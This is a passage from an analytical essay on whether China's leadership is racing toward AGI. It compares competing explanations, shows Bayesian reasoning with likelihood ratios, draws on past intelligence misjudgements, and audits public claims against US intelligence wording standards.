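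The idle chips are stronger evidence about the government, which could have ordered local officials to share them. Export controls don't explain why chips already in the country sat unused. But the waste could have come from either poor organisation or lack of interest. Sinolytics blames technical fragmentation, mismatched power supplies and inefficient institutions for the slow progress of China's national computing network. Beijing might have wanted to pool its chips and failed. The Skeptic has a good argument that there was no effective national push for AGI in 2024, but not a good argument that nobody wanted one.

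To tell the two explanations apart, an observer would have to look at how people use the chips they already have and what they do when they get more.

| Evidence | If AGI is the aim but chips are scarce | If AGI isn't a priority |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already in China | A few leading developers hold most of the best ones and keep them busy | Many owners hold them, and some sit idle |
| Main use | Training new models and running experiments | Serving customers, advertising and government offices |
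| New supplies | The largest training clusters get them first | They go wherever customers will pay |
| Foreign chips | Officials help laboratories get the best available | Officials favour Chinese chips even when they are slower |

The observer also needs to know who made the choice. If DeepSeek puts all its chips into one training run, that is evidence about the company. Evidence about Beijing would come from a government decision, such as taking chips from Alibaba and giving them to DeepSeek for the same purpose.

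Judging by the last row of the table, Beijing seems more interested in self-reliance than in speed. Feng (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that ByteDance was giving Chinese chips a larger share of its budget, partly to "heed Beijing’s call". A government trying to reach AGI in the next year or two would probably want its companies to use the fastest chips available. One that expected a long contest might accept slower chips now, because Washington could cut off the American ones at any time. RAND describes this as a trade-off between near-term progress on models and resilience to sanctions. Beijing's preference for Chinese chips is therefore evidence against a sprint to AGI, but not against a slower pursuit of it.

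The H200 shipments are a useful test because they add good chips to a market that has been short of them. If most of the chips go to training clusters at one or two laboratories, especially if officials arranged it, that would support the view that scarcity had been hiding an ambition to build AGI. If the internet companies use most of the chips to run chatbots and sell advertising, the Skeptic's explanation would look more plausible.

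## Weighing the evidence as a whole

Someone who has read the documents, the speeches and the spending figures still has to combine them into one judgment. Much of this evidence fits the claim that China is racing toward AGI, but it may fit other explanations just as well, so a speaker has to compare the claim with those explanations.

### Five explanations of the same facts

In a directed race, the Party leadership has ordered an urgent effort to reach AGI first. CSET comes closest to describing China this way. Its Wuhan report describes AGI as a goal that the national government shares with DeepSeek, and its *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* calls general AI a "state-sponsored goal" that China pursues by several routes at once. But a government can sponsor a goal without racing for it, so neither statement amounts to a claim that the leadership has ordered a race.

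If China is pursuing a broad industrial policy, Beijing wants AI mainly to make the economy more productive, and AGI research is one minor goal among many. Luong argues that China's open models and its manufacturing strength reinforce each other, because factories and logistics firms can use free models cheaply. A government could want those benefits whatever it thought about AGI.

Fast following means staying close behind the Americans and copying what works, without paying for the experiments that fail. VandeHei (2026) reports in *Inside China's mind on AI* that most of the experts Axios talks to think China trails the American frontier by about half a year, on a fraction of the investment. A good fast follower would be roughly that far behind, but so might a country racing toward AGI with too few chips.

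China may also be running several races at once, none of them aimed at AGI. Kyle Chan proposed this in a Brookings commentary on China's multiple AI races and developed it before a House committee in April 2026. Finally, China may have a concealed AGI programme, with its public policy serving as cover. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster suspects that a huge military complex in the capital could hide one.

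| Explanation | What we would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Directed race | Chips, money and researchers move to one or two AGI projects | Leading laboratories go short while the money goes to ordinary uses |
| Broad industrial policy | Targets for adoption and output, with some AGI research | Orders to train larger models at the expense of adoption |
| Fast following | Chinese models trail by a steady interval and speed up when American ones do | Expensive bets on methods that nobody has proven |
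| Several races | Heavy effort on cheap models, adoption and robots, even when chips are plentiful | New chips go mostly to the largest training runs |
| Concealed programme | Ordinary public policy, but with chips, power or people unaccounted for | Searches that should have found it turn up nothing |

These explanations overlap, and it is easy to imagine a mixture of industrial policy and fast following. The table is still useful because it keeps a speaker from comparing the race claim only with a weak alternative. For example, the 52 mentions of AI in the five-year plan are strong evidence that Beijing cares about AI, but almost no evidence against broad industrial policy, which would produce just as many.

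Chan's (2026) testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, shows how hard it can be to separate the explanations. It describes three races. In the first, Chinese laboratories are trying to get more out of each chip, for instance with models that activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text. In the second, they give models away to win users, and Alibaba's Qwen has overtaken Meta's Llama in popularity among developers. In the third, companies and officials want to put AI in physical machines. Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund.

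The efficiency race is weak evidence about goals, because a laboratory that wanted AGI and lacked chips would work on efficiency too. The work on robots and adoption is better evidence, since it uses money and engineers that could have gone to larger models. Chan attributes the pattern partly to shortages of chips and capital and partly to Beijing's priorities, so what Chinese companies do as they get more chips will be important evidence of their goals.

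Chan also told the committee flatly that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". To support this, he would need to explain why a national science funder supports work on humanlike learning and why the draft five-year plan includes brain-inspired general intelligence. It would have been easier to defend the weaker claim that AGI is not the policymakers' main goal.

His most useful comparison is with computer chips, where he thinks China does have a "Manhattan Project-like program". After American export controls in 2022 and 2023, Beijing made self-sufficiency in chips a priority across the whole supply chain. Huawei coordinates foundries and toolmakers, the state supports companies that are trying to replace foreign equipment, and the five-year plan calls for extraordinary measures. This shows what an all-out Chinese effort looks like, and outsiders could see it without access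 to secrets. They can see nothing comparable for AGI. Someone who believes China is racing can answer that an AGI project needs chips most, so a leadership planning to race would start with them. But worry about American sanctions would be enough to explain the same choice.

### How far a piece of evidence should move an estimate

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours a hypothesis. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability if it is false. A ratio of 3 means the evidence is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against the hypothesis, and evidence with a ratio of 1 makes no difference.

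To use the ratios, an analyst starts with her odds before looking at the evidence and multiplies:

final odds = starting odds × first ratio × second ratio × third ratio

Suppose she starts with odds of 1 to 3 for a directed race, which is a probability of 25%. She then considers three pieces of evidence from the public record. The percentages below are invented to show the method.

| Evidence | Probability if there is a directed race | Probability if there isn't | Ratio |
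|---|---|---|---|
| A national body funds research toward AGI | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| The five-year plan has no target for AGI | 56% | 80% | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek says it can't afford to train the largest models | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |

Her final odds are 1/3 × 1.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.175. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.175/1.175, or about 15%.

The funding has a ratio of only 1.5 because a large country funds research on most things, whether or not its leaders are in a hurry. DeepSeek's shortage of money has the largest effect of the three, since leaders in a hurry could easily fix it. With this method, two people can also see exactly where they disagree. Someone who thinks Beijing would keep an AGI target out of a public plan even if it had one should give the second item a ratio of 1, which raises the result to 20%.

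The starting odds matter more than that. With the same three ratios, an analyst who starts at even odds ends at 34%, and one who starts at 1 to 9 ends at between 5% and 6%. The starting odds should reflect general knowledge, such as how often governments in China's position attempt crash programmes. They should also reflect the argument that great powers pursue decisive weapons, and the doubter's reply that Beijing calls many technologies strategic and handles most of them with subsidies and targets. An analyst who uses either argument to set the starting odds can't use it again as evidence.

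### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each item adds information that the others don't. Suppose five articles report that a national body funds AGI research, all based on the same announcement. An analyst who treats them as five pieces of evidence multiplies her odds by 1.5 five times, or by about 7.6 in total. Her final odds rise to about 0.89, a probability of 47%. That is about three times the probability she would reach by counting the announcement once, although the other four articles told her nothing new about China.

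It is easy to count the same evidence more than once, because the literature on China and AGI is small and its writers cite one another. Three CSET reports, for example, attribute the goal of AGI to China, but the Wuhan report relies partly on CSET's study of 850 papers, which in turn relies on the 2017 plan. A reader who spends a few minutes following the endnotes will find that the reports are closer to one source on the government's intention than to several.

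Doubters can also count the same evidence more than once. Someone who cites Chan's essay, his Brookings commentary, his testimony and the RAND study he co-wrote is relying mostly on one well-informed analyst's judgment. Similarly, AGI is absent from the AI+ opinions, the government's work report and the plan's headline indicators, but these omissions probably reflect a single decision about priorities, so multiplying by 0.7 for each one would overstate their weight.

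A second report can still add evidence if its author checked the original Chinese text or asked an official who had no part in the first report, because either check makes a mistake less likely. The analyst should ask how much the second report would surprise her after reading the first. If it wouldn't surprise her at all, its likelihood ratio is 1.

### Three ways to misjudge a piece of evidence

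Zilan Qian argues that popular accounts of Chinese strength rest on three errors: mistaking ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and examples for the whole landscape. She is writing about what China can do, and she wants to explain why Americans never feel far enough ahead to slow down.

Electricity is her clearest example of a resource mistaken for a capability. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. The example of data involves both this error and the mistake about ambitions. Beijing has declared data a strategic national asset, but only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and laboratories in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. The specialised data that now matters more comes from an industry that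 is still young in China.

She illustrates her point about examples with the return of famous researchers from America, such as Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Yao Shunyu of Tencent. In one sample of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. That is a good reason not to infer an exodus from two names. It is weaker evidence about researchers who trained in China and never left, and believers also cite DeepSeek as proof that China can train its own researchers.

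Each of these errors has a counterpart in judgments about what China intends. Some people treat Tang Jie's ambition as Beijing's policy, or a data centre as a plan to build AGI. Doubters make the reverse mistakes. They may infer a lack of ambition from China's half-year lag, though a country can be behind and still be trying hard, or a lack of interest from its shortage of chips. When they cite Baidu's Robin Li or the ministry's request for clusters of 1,024 chips, they too are relying on single examples.

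### What secrecy can and can't explain

People who suspect a hidden Chinese programme often explain the lack of evidence by saying that Beijing would naturally hide it. This is true, so a lack of evidence counts less heavily against a hidden programme than against an open one, but it still doesn't support the claim that a hidden programme exists.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a concealed programme exists, and a 60% chance that a thorough search would miss it if it does. Leaving aside false alarms, the search will find nothing if there is no programme. Finding nothing therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.6, and her estimate falls from 10% to about 6%. If she decides that any search would miss the programme, the ratio is 1 and her estimate stays at 10%. Finding nothing can't raise her estimate, because it is at least as likely when there is no programme as when there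 is one.

Webster's suspicion about Beijing Military City illustrates this. The complex covers about 1,500 acres, shows signs of underground construction, and has a lake nearby that could cool a data centre and partly mask its heat. Webster admits that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and adds that a Party committed to a covert programme would try to conceal the evidence. He thinks the site is probably a hardened command centre, which would also be large, guarded and partly underground, so those features hardly help to show whether it also contains an AGI project. The site is worth watching, and Webster is right to say only that it may house one.

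A failed search also proves more when the thing being sought is large. A secret decision by a few leaders could leave no trace for years, whereas a project with 100,000 chips needs buildings, power, cooling and a large staff. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that outsiders can mostly detect very large computing sites but can't fully rule out deliberately hidden ones. The lack of evidence is therefore a fair argument against a very large programme but a poor one against a plan or a small team.

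Doubters sometimes forget this limit. In a 2025 article in The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote that China "does not appear to be racing" toward AGI and that there were no signs of a Manhattan-type project. By the end of the article, they wrote that China "is not presently racing". The later wording goes beyond reporting what they found, because it assumes that they would have noticed a race if there had been one.

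Silence does count in favour of a secret programme when we would otherwise expect to hear something. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. Leading physicists would normally have kept publishing, so he inferred that they were working on a bomb. A similar sign in China would be several well-known AI researchers who stopped publishing and left their companies without explanation, or a large number of chips that never turned up in any known data centre.

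### Past mistakes about adversaries

The best-known American overestimate of the Cold War was the missile gap. In the late 1950s, intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Analysts had inferred what Soviet leaders would order from what Soviet factories could build, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the danger in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped bring the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers.

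In 1976 Team B, a group of outside experts, reviewed the CIA's estimates of Soviet strategy and concluded that they were too complacent. The team found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a working system for finding submarines without listening for them, and suggested that this might mean the Soviets had already deployed one in secret. An internal review in 1989 found that even the CIA's estimates had for years overstated how fast Soviet strategic forces would modernise.

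The American assessment of Iraq's weapons combined several of these mistakes. In October 2002 American agencies judged that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, whose claims filled about a hundred separate intelligence reports. Analysts also attributed gaps in the evidence to Iraq's skill at deception. They had some reason to, because inspectors had discovered after the 1991 war that Iraq's earlier nuclear programme was much further along than anyone had thought, and missing it had made the agencies readier to believe in another hidden programme.

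American intelligence has also underestimated its adversaries. In July 1949 it judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Washington knew that Stalin wanted a bomb but was wrong about how soon he could get one, partly because it didn't know how much his spies had learned from the American project. This case is a reason not to infer from China's present lag that it couldn't reach AGI first, but it isn't evidence that China is trying to.

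The Soviet biological weapons programme is a more direct example of a state hiding its intentions. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons, and soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly developed them with a staff of tens of thousands. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

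Biopreparat succeeded for so long because its laboratories looked like a pharmaceutical industry, much as an AGI project could look like a technology company. Its history is a good reason to check Chinese promises about AI safety before relying on them. Still, the programme left traces, including the anthrax outbreak, which gave some American officials specific grounds to suspect the truth at the time.

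We can't use these five cases to estimate how often governments overestimate their rivals, because people remember spectacular mistakes more than estimates that were about right. The cases are more useful as a list of bad habits to check for, and most of those habits already appear in arguments about China and AGI.

### How leaders and intelligence services read intentions

In a 2013 article, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how governments judge their adversaries. She examined British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She asked which signs people relied on, not whether their conclusions were correct.

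Political leaders relied heavily on personal impressions. After meeting Hitler, Neville Chamberlain was satisfied that Hitler would keep his word, even though colleagues pointed to the promises he had already broken. Reagan's private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change his view of Soviet aims. Leaders paid attention to tone of voice, mannerisms and mood, and tended to neglect duller evidence such as weapons inventories and doctrinal manuals, even when it was reliable.

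They also saw what they expected to see. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, kept believing the Soviet Union was expansionist even after it took expensive and reassuring steps. Sir Robert Vansittart of the British Foreign Office recognised the danger from Germany early, but he had started with a more hostile view of the country than his colleagues had. Someone who always expects the worst will sometimes be right before everyone else, so any assessment of his record should also count the times he was wrong.

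Intelligence services relied on military inventories instead, which kept them from being charmed but led to a different mistake. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff estimated that Germany wouldn't be ready for war before January 1942, and they expected Hitler to wait until he was ready. He went to war in September 1939. Yarhi-Milo also found that American analysts sometimes assumed something about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those estimates as evidence of Soviet intentions.

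An analyst could easily repeat this mistake with AI by assuming that Beijing will pool its chips, calculating that the pooled chips could train a frontier model, and then presenting that capacity as a sign that Beijing wants AGI. Analysts can avoid this circular reasoning by listing the assumptions behind their capability estimate and removing any that concern intentions.

An executive who has had a frank dinner with a Chinese founder, or a president who has just met Xi Jinping, will probably repeat Chamberlain's mistake and trust the memory of the meeting more than a funding notice from the industry ministry. According to an article in War on the Rocks on how analysts treat leaders' rhetoric, discounting public statements has often been defensible because leaders posture, bluff and deceive. The same reasoning applies to what they say in private. A meeting, however vivid, should be weighed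 by its likelihood ratio like any other evidence. If Xi would have been just as friendly while planning a race, the ratio is 1 and his friendliness is not evidence either way.

### ChinaTalk's verdict and the signs of change

In early 2025, ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had won its staged debate, especially on government policy. AI was only one of many technologies that policymakers cared about, and there was still no central AGI project. Beijing had spent only about $300 million on its earlier AI "megaproject", divided among dozens of small research projects. Chinese laboratories also had far less funding than American ones.

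The Believer's best argument was that DeepSeek had changed the mood. The venture capitalist Allen Zhu, who had dismissed AGI advocates as "delusional" a year earlier, said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in AGI. ChinaTalk accepted that momentum was building but doubted it would lead to a crash programme.

The debate is a fair summary of the public evidence at the time, but ChinaTalk wrote both parts, so they don't count as two independent sources for the verdict. The debate is useful because it specifies what would count as a change: a drastic pooling of resources by the state or big investors, together with a shift in how they talk in public. Both the pooling of resources and the public rhetoric have changed somewhat since then.

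| Sign | Movement toward it in 2026 | Reasons to think it hasn't arrived |
|---|---|---|
| The government centralises resources | A call for an integrated national computing network; reported pressure on companies to match Anthropic's Mythos | Chips remain spread among competing companies, and DeepSeek is short of money |
| Major investors centralise resources | Much higher spending by ByteDance and Alibaba | Each company invests in its own business, and most of the uses are commercial |
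| Public tone changes | The security minister calls AI the main battleground with America; Qiushi warns of an intelligence explosion | Adoption still dominates official plans, and Xi hasn't been reported to call AGI a national goal |

VandeHei summarized Chinese policy in September 2026 by saying that Beijing cared most about adoption and state control. He also noted that computing power has its own chapter in the new five-year plan. That is a change of emphasis, but a country needs computing power as much to put AI in every factory as to pursue AGI.

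ChinaTalk's test could miss a concealed programme, which would centralise resources without any change of tone. It is also demanding when applied to investors, whose money could support several competing AGI projects without being centralised. But centralised resources and a change of tone are good signs to watch for in judging whether China's leadership is racing toward AGI, and by late 2026 neither had clearly appeared.

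If the report is accurate, the pressure to match Mythos is the most important new evidence. It counts against broad industrial policy as an explanation, but it gives little reason to favor a race over fast following. The pressure came after an American company had released the system, which would be expected under either explanation.

Even if China is only following the United States now, it could start racing quickly. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, an essay on China and the future of AI, recounts how the 1991 Gulf War shocked Chinese leaders by showing how far their army had fallen behind, so they ordered it to prepare for high-technology warfare. An American announcement of something close to AGI might have a similar effect. For now, the best available clue is whether China commits its chips and money before an American breakthrough, as a government determined to be first would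 have to do, or waits for one.

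## Wording, checking and correcting the claim

An analyst who thinks there is about a 15% chance that China's leaders have ordered a race to AGI has to word her claim so that readers come away with roughly the same estimate. American intelligence agencies have often faced this problem, and their rules for wording such claims are public.

### The agencies' rules

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for written analysis in American intelligence agencies. The Director of National Intelligence issued it in 2007, after the mistaken judgement about Iraq's weapons, and revised it in 2015. Four of its nine standards of "analytic tradecraft" deal with faults common in talk about China and AGI.

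Analysts must describe their sources, including how good they are. A reader learns almost nothing from "Chinese policy documents", but she can judge how much to rely on a source described as "a city's subsidy scheme from 2023, which I read in translation".

People who say that China is racing toward AGI must express their uncertainty and explain where it comes from. A speaker may be unsure because the Politburo is secretive, because the term 通用人工智能 (usually translated as "AGI") is ambiguous, or because she hasn't read the five-year plan. Her audience would want to know which reason applies, because she could resolve the last one in an afternoon by reading the plan.

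Anyone who says China is racing toward AGI must separate information from assumptions and judgements. The fact that Zhipu's founder told his staff to work on self-improving AI is information. The belief that Beijing wants him to do this is an assumption, and "China is racing" is a judgement that depends on that assumption.

Anyone who says China is racing toward AGI must also consider other explanations and name signs that would make one of them more likely. They must say why the evidence points to a race rather than to industrial policy or fast following, and what Beijing might do that would settle the question.

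The directive doesn't bind commissioners, executives or columnists, and an analyst can follow all of it and still be wrong. But it gives readers a list of things to look for and defines its words for probability.

| Term | Alternative term | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
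| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

"May", "might" and "could" aren't in the table. Someone who says that China may be racing toward AGI could mean 3% or 60%.

The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which is how solid the basis for a judgement is. Analysts must not put both in one sentence, because "we have high confidence that a race is unlikely" is easy to misread. An analyst could write that China is unlikely to be racing toward AGI, and then, in a new sentence, that her confidence is low because she has only public sources, so new evidence could change her judgement considerably.

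### How readers take "probable"

The agencies define their terms because of a lesson Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 his office judged that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent said he had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, so they had approved the same sentence while disagreeing about whether an attack was likely.

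Kent proposed fixed numerical meanings for words like "probable", which he wanted to mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. That is somewhat higher than the directive's range. Colleagues he called the "poets" resisted because they thought numbers gave a false air of precision.

Later experiments support Kent's worry. David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from the UN climate panel's reports, in which "very likely" means a chance of more than 90%. Many readers took it to mean much less, even when they could consult the panel's definitions. In a 2019 experiment with 924 people, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the directive's terms. Without guidance, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges only 32% of the time. A link to the table or a pop-up note hardly helped. When the range appeared in brackets beside the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", the figure rose to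 66%.

A speaker who wants her audience to understand "unlikely" should put the number next to the word every time she uses it. Even in the best condition, a third of the interpretations were wrong, which is a reason to also say what the number means in practice, such as whether she would spend money on it.

### An audit of "China is racing towards AGI"

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and senior adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, gave Reuters a reason that day: "China is racing towards AGI ... It's critical that we take them extremely seriously" (Martina and Tong, 2024, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*).

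Helberg made his statement without qualification and didn't specify who in China is racing or how he knows. Because he was a commissioner and made the statement on the day a long official report was released, readers may also assume that the evidence is in the report.

The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of Helberg's claim that day. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he wrote that the 793-page report contains none and mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in recommending that America race to build it. Dean Ball, who writes the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, separately found the term only in the recommendation, "near as I can tell". He added that the report doesn't justify the proposed Manhattan Project either.

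The report's chapter on technology, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), supports them. AGI appears in the recommendation at the front, but the long discussion of chips, computing power, models and data that follows never mentions it. Lovely wrote that the whole report has 344 endnotes, but this chapter alone has 626. His finding doesn't depend on that number, but a critic who complains about thin evidence should correct it.

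He also listed technical mistakes, which are easy to confirm. The chapter refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI "a closed model". These mistakes are a reason to double-check what the Commission wrote about AI systems, but they aren't evidence about what China's leaders want.

The chapter does contain much evidence of Chinese ambition. The Commission found that the Party was prioritising AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries to become a world leader in science and technology. Besides the national chip fund, it described a plan to raise national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025 and a network meant to pool computing capacity across the country. It also reported that Chinese commentators regard a Google program's 2017 defeat of the country's top Go player as a "Sputnik moment". Helberg could have cited this evidence to show that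 China's leaders want to lead the world in AI.

Some of the chapter's evidence counts against the claim that China is racing toward AGI. The Commission warned that China risked holding back its own AI with tight rules on language models. Companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers were "safe", along with thousands that it should refuse. The Commission also quoted research that found most of the state's investment funds for strategic industries fall short of their goals. This evidence doesn't disprove a race, but anyone who cites the chapter to assert one would have to address it.

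The missing evidence would show that China wasn't racing only if the Commission's researchers had looked for signs of an AGI programme and found none. The recommendation's style didn't match the rest, so Ball suspected that somebody had inserted it late, as a "trial balloon". If he was right, the researchers may never have looked for such signs, and their silence is evidence about how the Commission wrote its report rather than about China.

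### What could be said for Helberg

His quotation has an ellipsis in the middle. He may have given Reuters a reason that the reporters cut.

Helberg may also have relied on secret information. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2025), the commissioners receive both classified and unclassified briefings and report some of what they learn in classified form. An unclassified report could lack evidence that a commissioner had seen. But if so, Helberg could have told Reuters that his view came from intelligence without revealing any of it.

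Helberg had also had time to get any public evidence into the report. The chapter draws on a hearing held in February 2024, more than nine months before he spoke to Reuters. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), the transcript of that hearing, lists an opening statement by him. When Lovely published, Helberg had not replied to his request for comment.

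A year later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had turned its attention to quantum technology. Its *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (2025) reprints a recommendation called "Quantum First" from that year's annual report. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes the annual report's argument that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy". This argument is about what the leader would gain and gives no reason to think that Beijing is pursuing AGI.

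A 2026 paper from the Commission's staff makes Helberg's sentence harder to defend. In it, Ngor Luong, a witness for the 2024 hearing who later joined the staff, distinguishes AGI from the Chinese idea of broadly useful "general AI". Helberg spoke to Reuters before the paper existed, but the distinction would have been useful to him.

Helberg's statement falls short of the directive's standards because he gave no source, indicated no uncertainty, didn't separate fact from inference, and offered no alternative. The statement may still have been true. Based on what the Commission had published, he could have said, "China's leaders want to lead the world in AI, and I'm worried that they will decide AGI is the way to do it."

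### How the quotation travelled

Lovely complained that Helberg's words appeared "unchallenged" in a Reuters story of about 300 words, which far more people would read than the report. CNAS, the Washington think tank where Helberg was an adjunct fellow, then posted an excerpt on its website that includes the quotation but no evidence for it. The claim now appeared under the names of a congressional commission, a news agency and a think tank, but its source in all three cases was Helberg's remark.

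Other outlets reached a similar conclusion without relying on Helberg. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, wrote that the Commission had stressed the risk of falling behind China in AGI and had raised concerns that AGI could tilt the global balance of power. The chapter makes that second point about AI in general. *The New Cold War* (Snider, 2024), in InformationWeek, described the proposal as a way to build AI that can outthink humans "before China can win the AI arms race". A quick reader of this coverage would take the Commission's evidence about chips and data centres as evidence of a contest over AGI.

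Some people did ask for the evidence. Transformer repeated the quotation in its weekly newsletter, immediately followed by Ball's and Lovely's objections, but it overstated Lovely's. It reported him as pointing out that the recommendation was "based on a false premise". Lovely had found only that the Commission hadn't supported its claim, and he wrote that he was not asserting that China was "definitively NOT rushing to build AGI".

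Something similar happened in a long comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, which Lovely later added at the foot of his own article. Gwern summarised a podcast in which Steve Hsu said he had found no interest in an AI arms race among the investors, officials and researchers he spoke to in Shanghai and Beijing. Gwern reasonably gives this some weight because Hsu had long talked up Chinese technology, so he wasn't hearing what he wanted to hear. But Gwern reduces one traveller's impressions to "There is no race", which is as unqualified as anything Helberg said.

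### Auditing a denial

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, has described the race narrative as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". On its face, this is about who tells the story, so people who doubt the race claim would be misreading it if they quoted it as a denial that China is racing. Even if Americans invented the narrative out of self-interest, it could still happen to be true.

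The claim is mostly plausible as an account of where the story came from. The best-known versions come from American companies, commissions and essayists. But "almost entirely" goes rather far, because some of the material comes from Chinese sources. China's security minister has called AI the main battleground with the United States. CSET reports that the institutions behind the Wuhan platform announced it in 2021 as a basis for 自主可控通用人工智能, which CSET translates as "autonomously controllable AGI". The translation is open to dispute, but the ambition came from the Chinese institutions themselves.

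Ó hÉigeartaigh's actual denial is in a 2025 article he wrote with Kristy Loke for The Wire China, which moves from saying that China does not appear to be racing to saying that it is "not presently racing". The article's sourcing is much better than Helberg's. It cites the AI+ initiative, the leadership's 2024 resolution on reform, a 2025 law to protect private business, and the lack of any sign of a Manhattan-type project, all of which a reader can look up.

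Their most important source is harder to check. They write that "most of China's influential policy advisors" doubt that AGI is imminent, but they name none of them and don't explain how they counted. They also admit that it is unclear whether China's top leaders regard AGI as desirable, which fits badly with the unqualified sentence at the end. If they don't know whether the leaders want AGI, they can't be sure that the leaders aren't pursuing it.

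Part of the paper's argument assumes, without saying so, that a country regulating AI is not also racing to build it. The paper presents China's work on an AI law, its new safety association and its calls for global cooperation as evidence against a race. But a country can do both. Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes while companies in those countries competed to build stronger models. The evidence about governance supports the paper's other conclusion, that there is room to cooperate with Beijing, much better than it supports the claim that China is not racing toward AGI.

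They don't discuss a concealed programme. Unlike Helberg, they date their claim, using the word "presently", so nobody should quote it in December 2026 as a description of China now. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues worded the same view better, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". "Appear" limits the claim to what outsiders can see, and "yet" means that readers should keep checking.

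Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's article deserves far more trust than Helberg's remark because it gives reasons that readers can examine, although its unqualified conclusion is stronger than those reasons support.

### Three sentences for December 2026

A careful speaker could defend each of these, and the wording becomes more cautious as the claim becomes more ambitious.

1. "Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, are trying to build AGI."
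2. "The Chinese state pays for some research toward human-level AI, but its published plans put much more weight on getting AI into use."
3. "I think it very unlikely (5–20%) that China's leaders have ordered an urgent effort to reach AGI first, but I have only public evidence, which could miss a small or recent programme."

A speaker can say without hedging that several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, because their founders have said so and have staff working on it. She should have the founders' definitions of AGI ready in case anyone asks. She shouldn't shorten "several Chinese companies" to "China".

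The second wording is also unhedged, and it needs its second half because the first half alone, though true of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, would mislead people about the five-year plan. "Human-level" also commits the speaker to one reading of 通用人工智能. A speaker who isn't sure of that reading can say "research toward what officials call general AI".

The number in the third sentence is a judgement, and careful people will choose different ones. Someone who starts out more convinced that great powers chase decisive weapons might write "unlikely (20–45%)". Neither that range nor the original would justify dropping the number and saying that China is racing. A doubter can use the same sentence, since it is about as strong a denial as the public evidence allows, so two people who have argued about China for years might both accept it.

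Careful wording can still be short enough for a speech. The first version is twelve words long. The third could be shortened for television to "Beijing probably hasn't ordered a race to AGI, but we should be ready if it does," and the audience could still tell which part is a guess. Helberg's policy advice, to take China extremely seriously, would fit after any of these versions.

### When to correct, and how loudly

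Another of the directive's standards is that analysts explain how a judgement has changed since they last wrote about it, or why it hasn't. A public speaker's audience won't look up her earlier estimates, so she has to offer this explanation unprompted.

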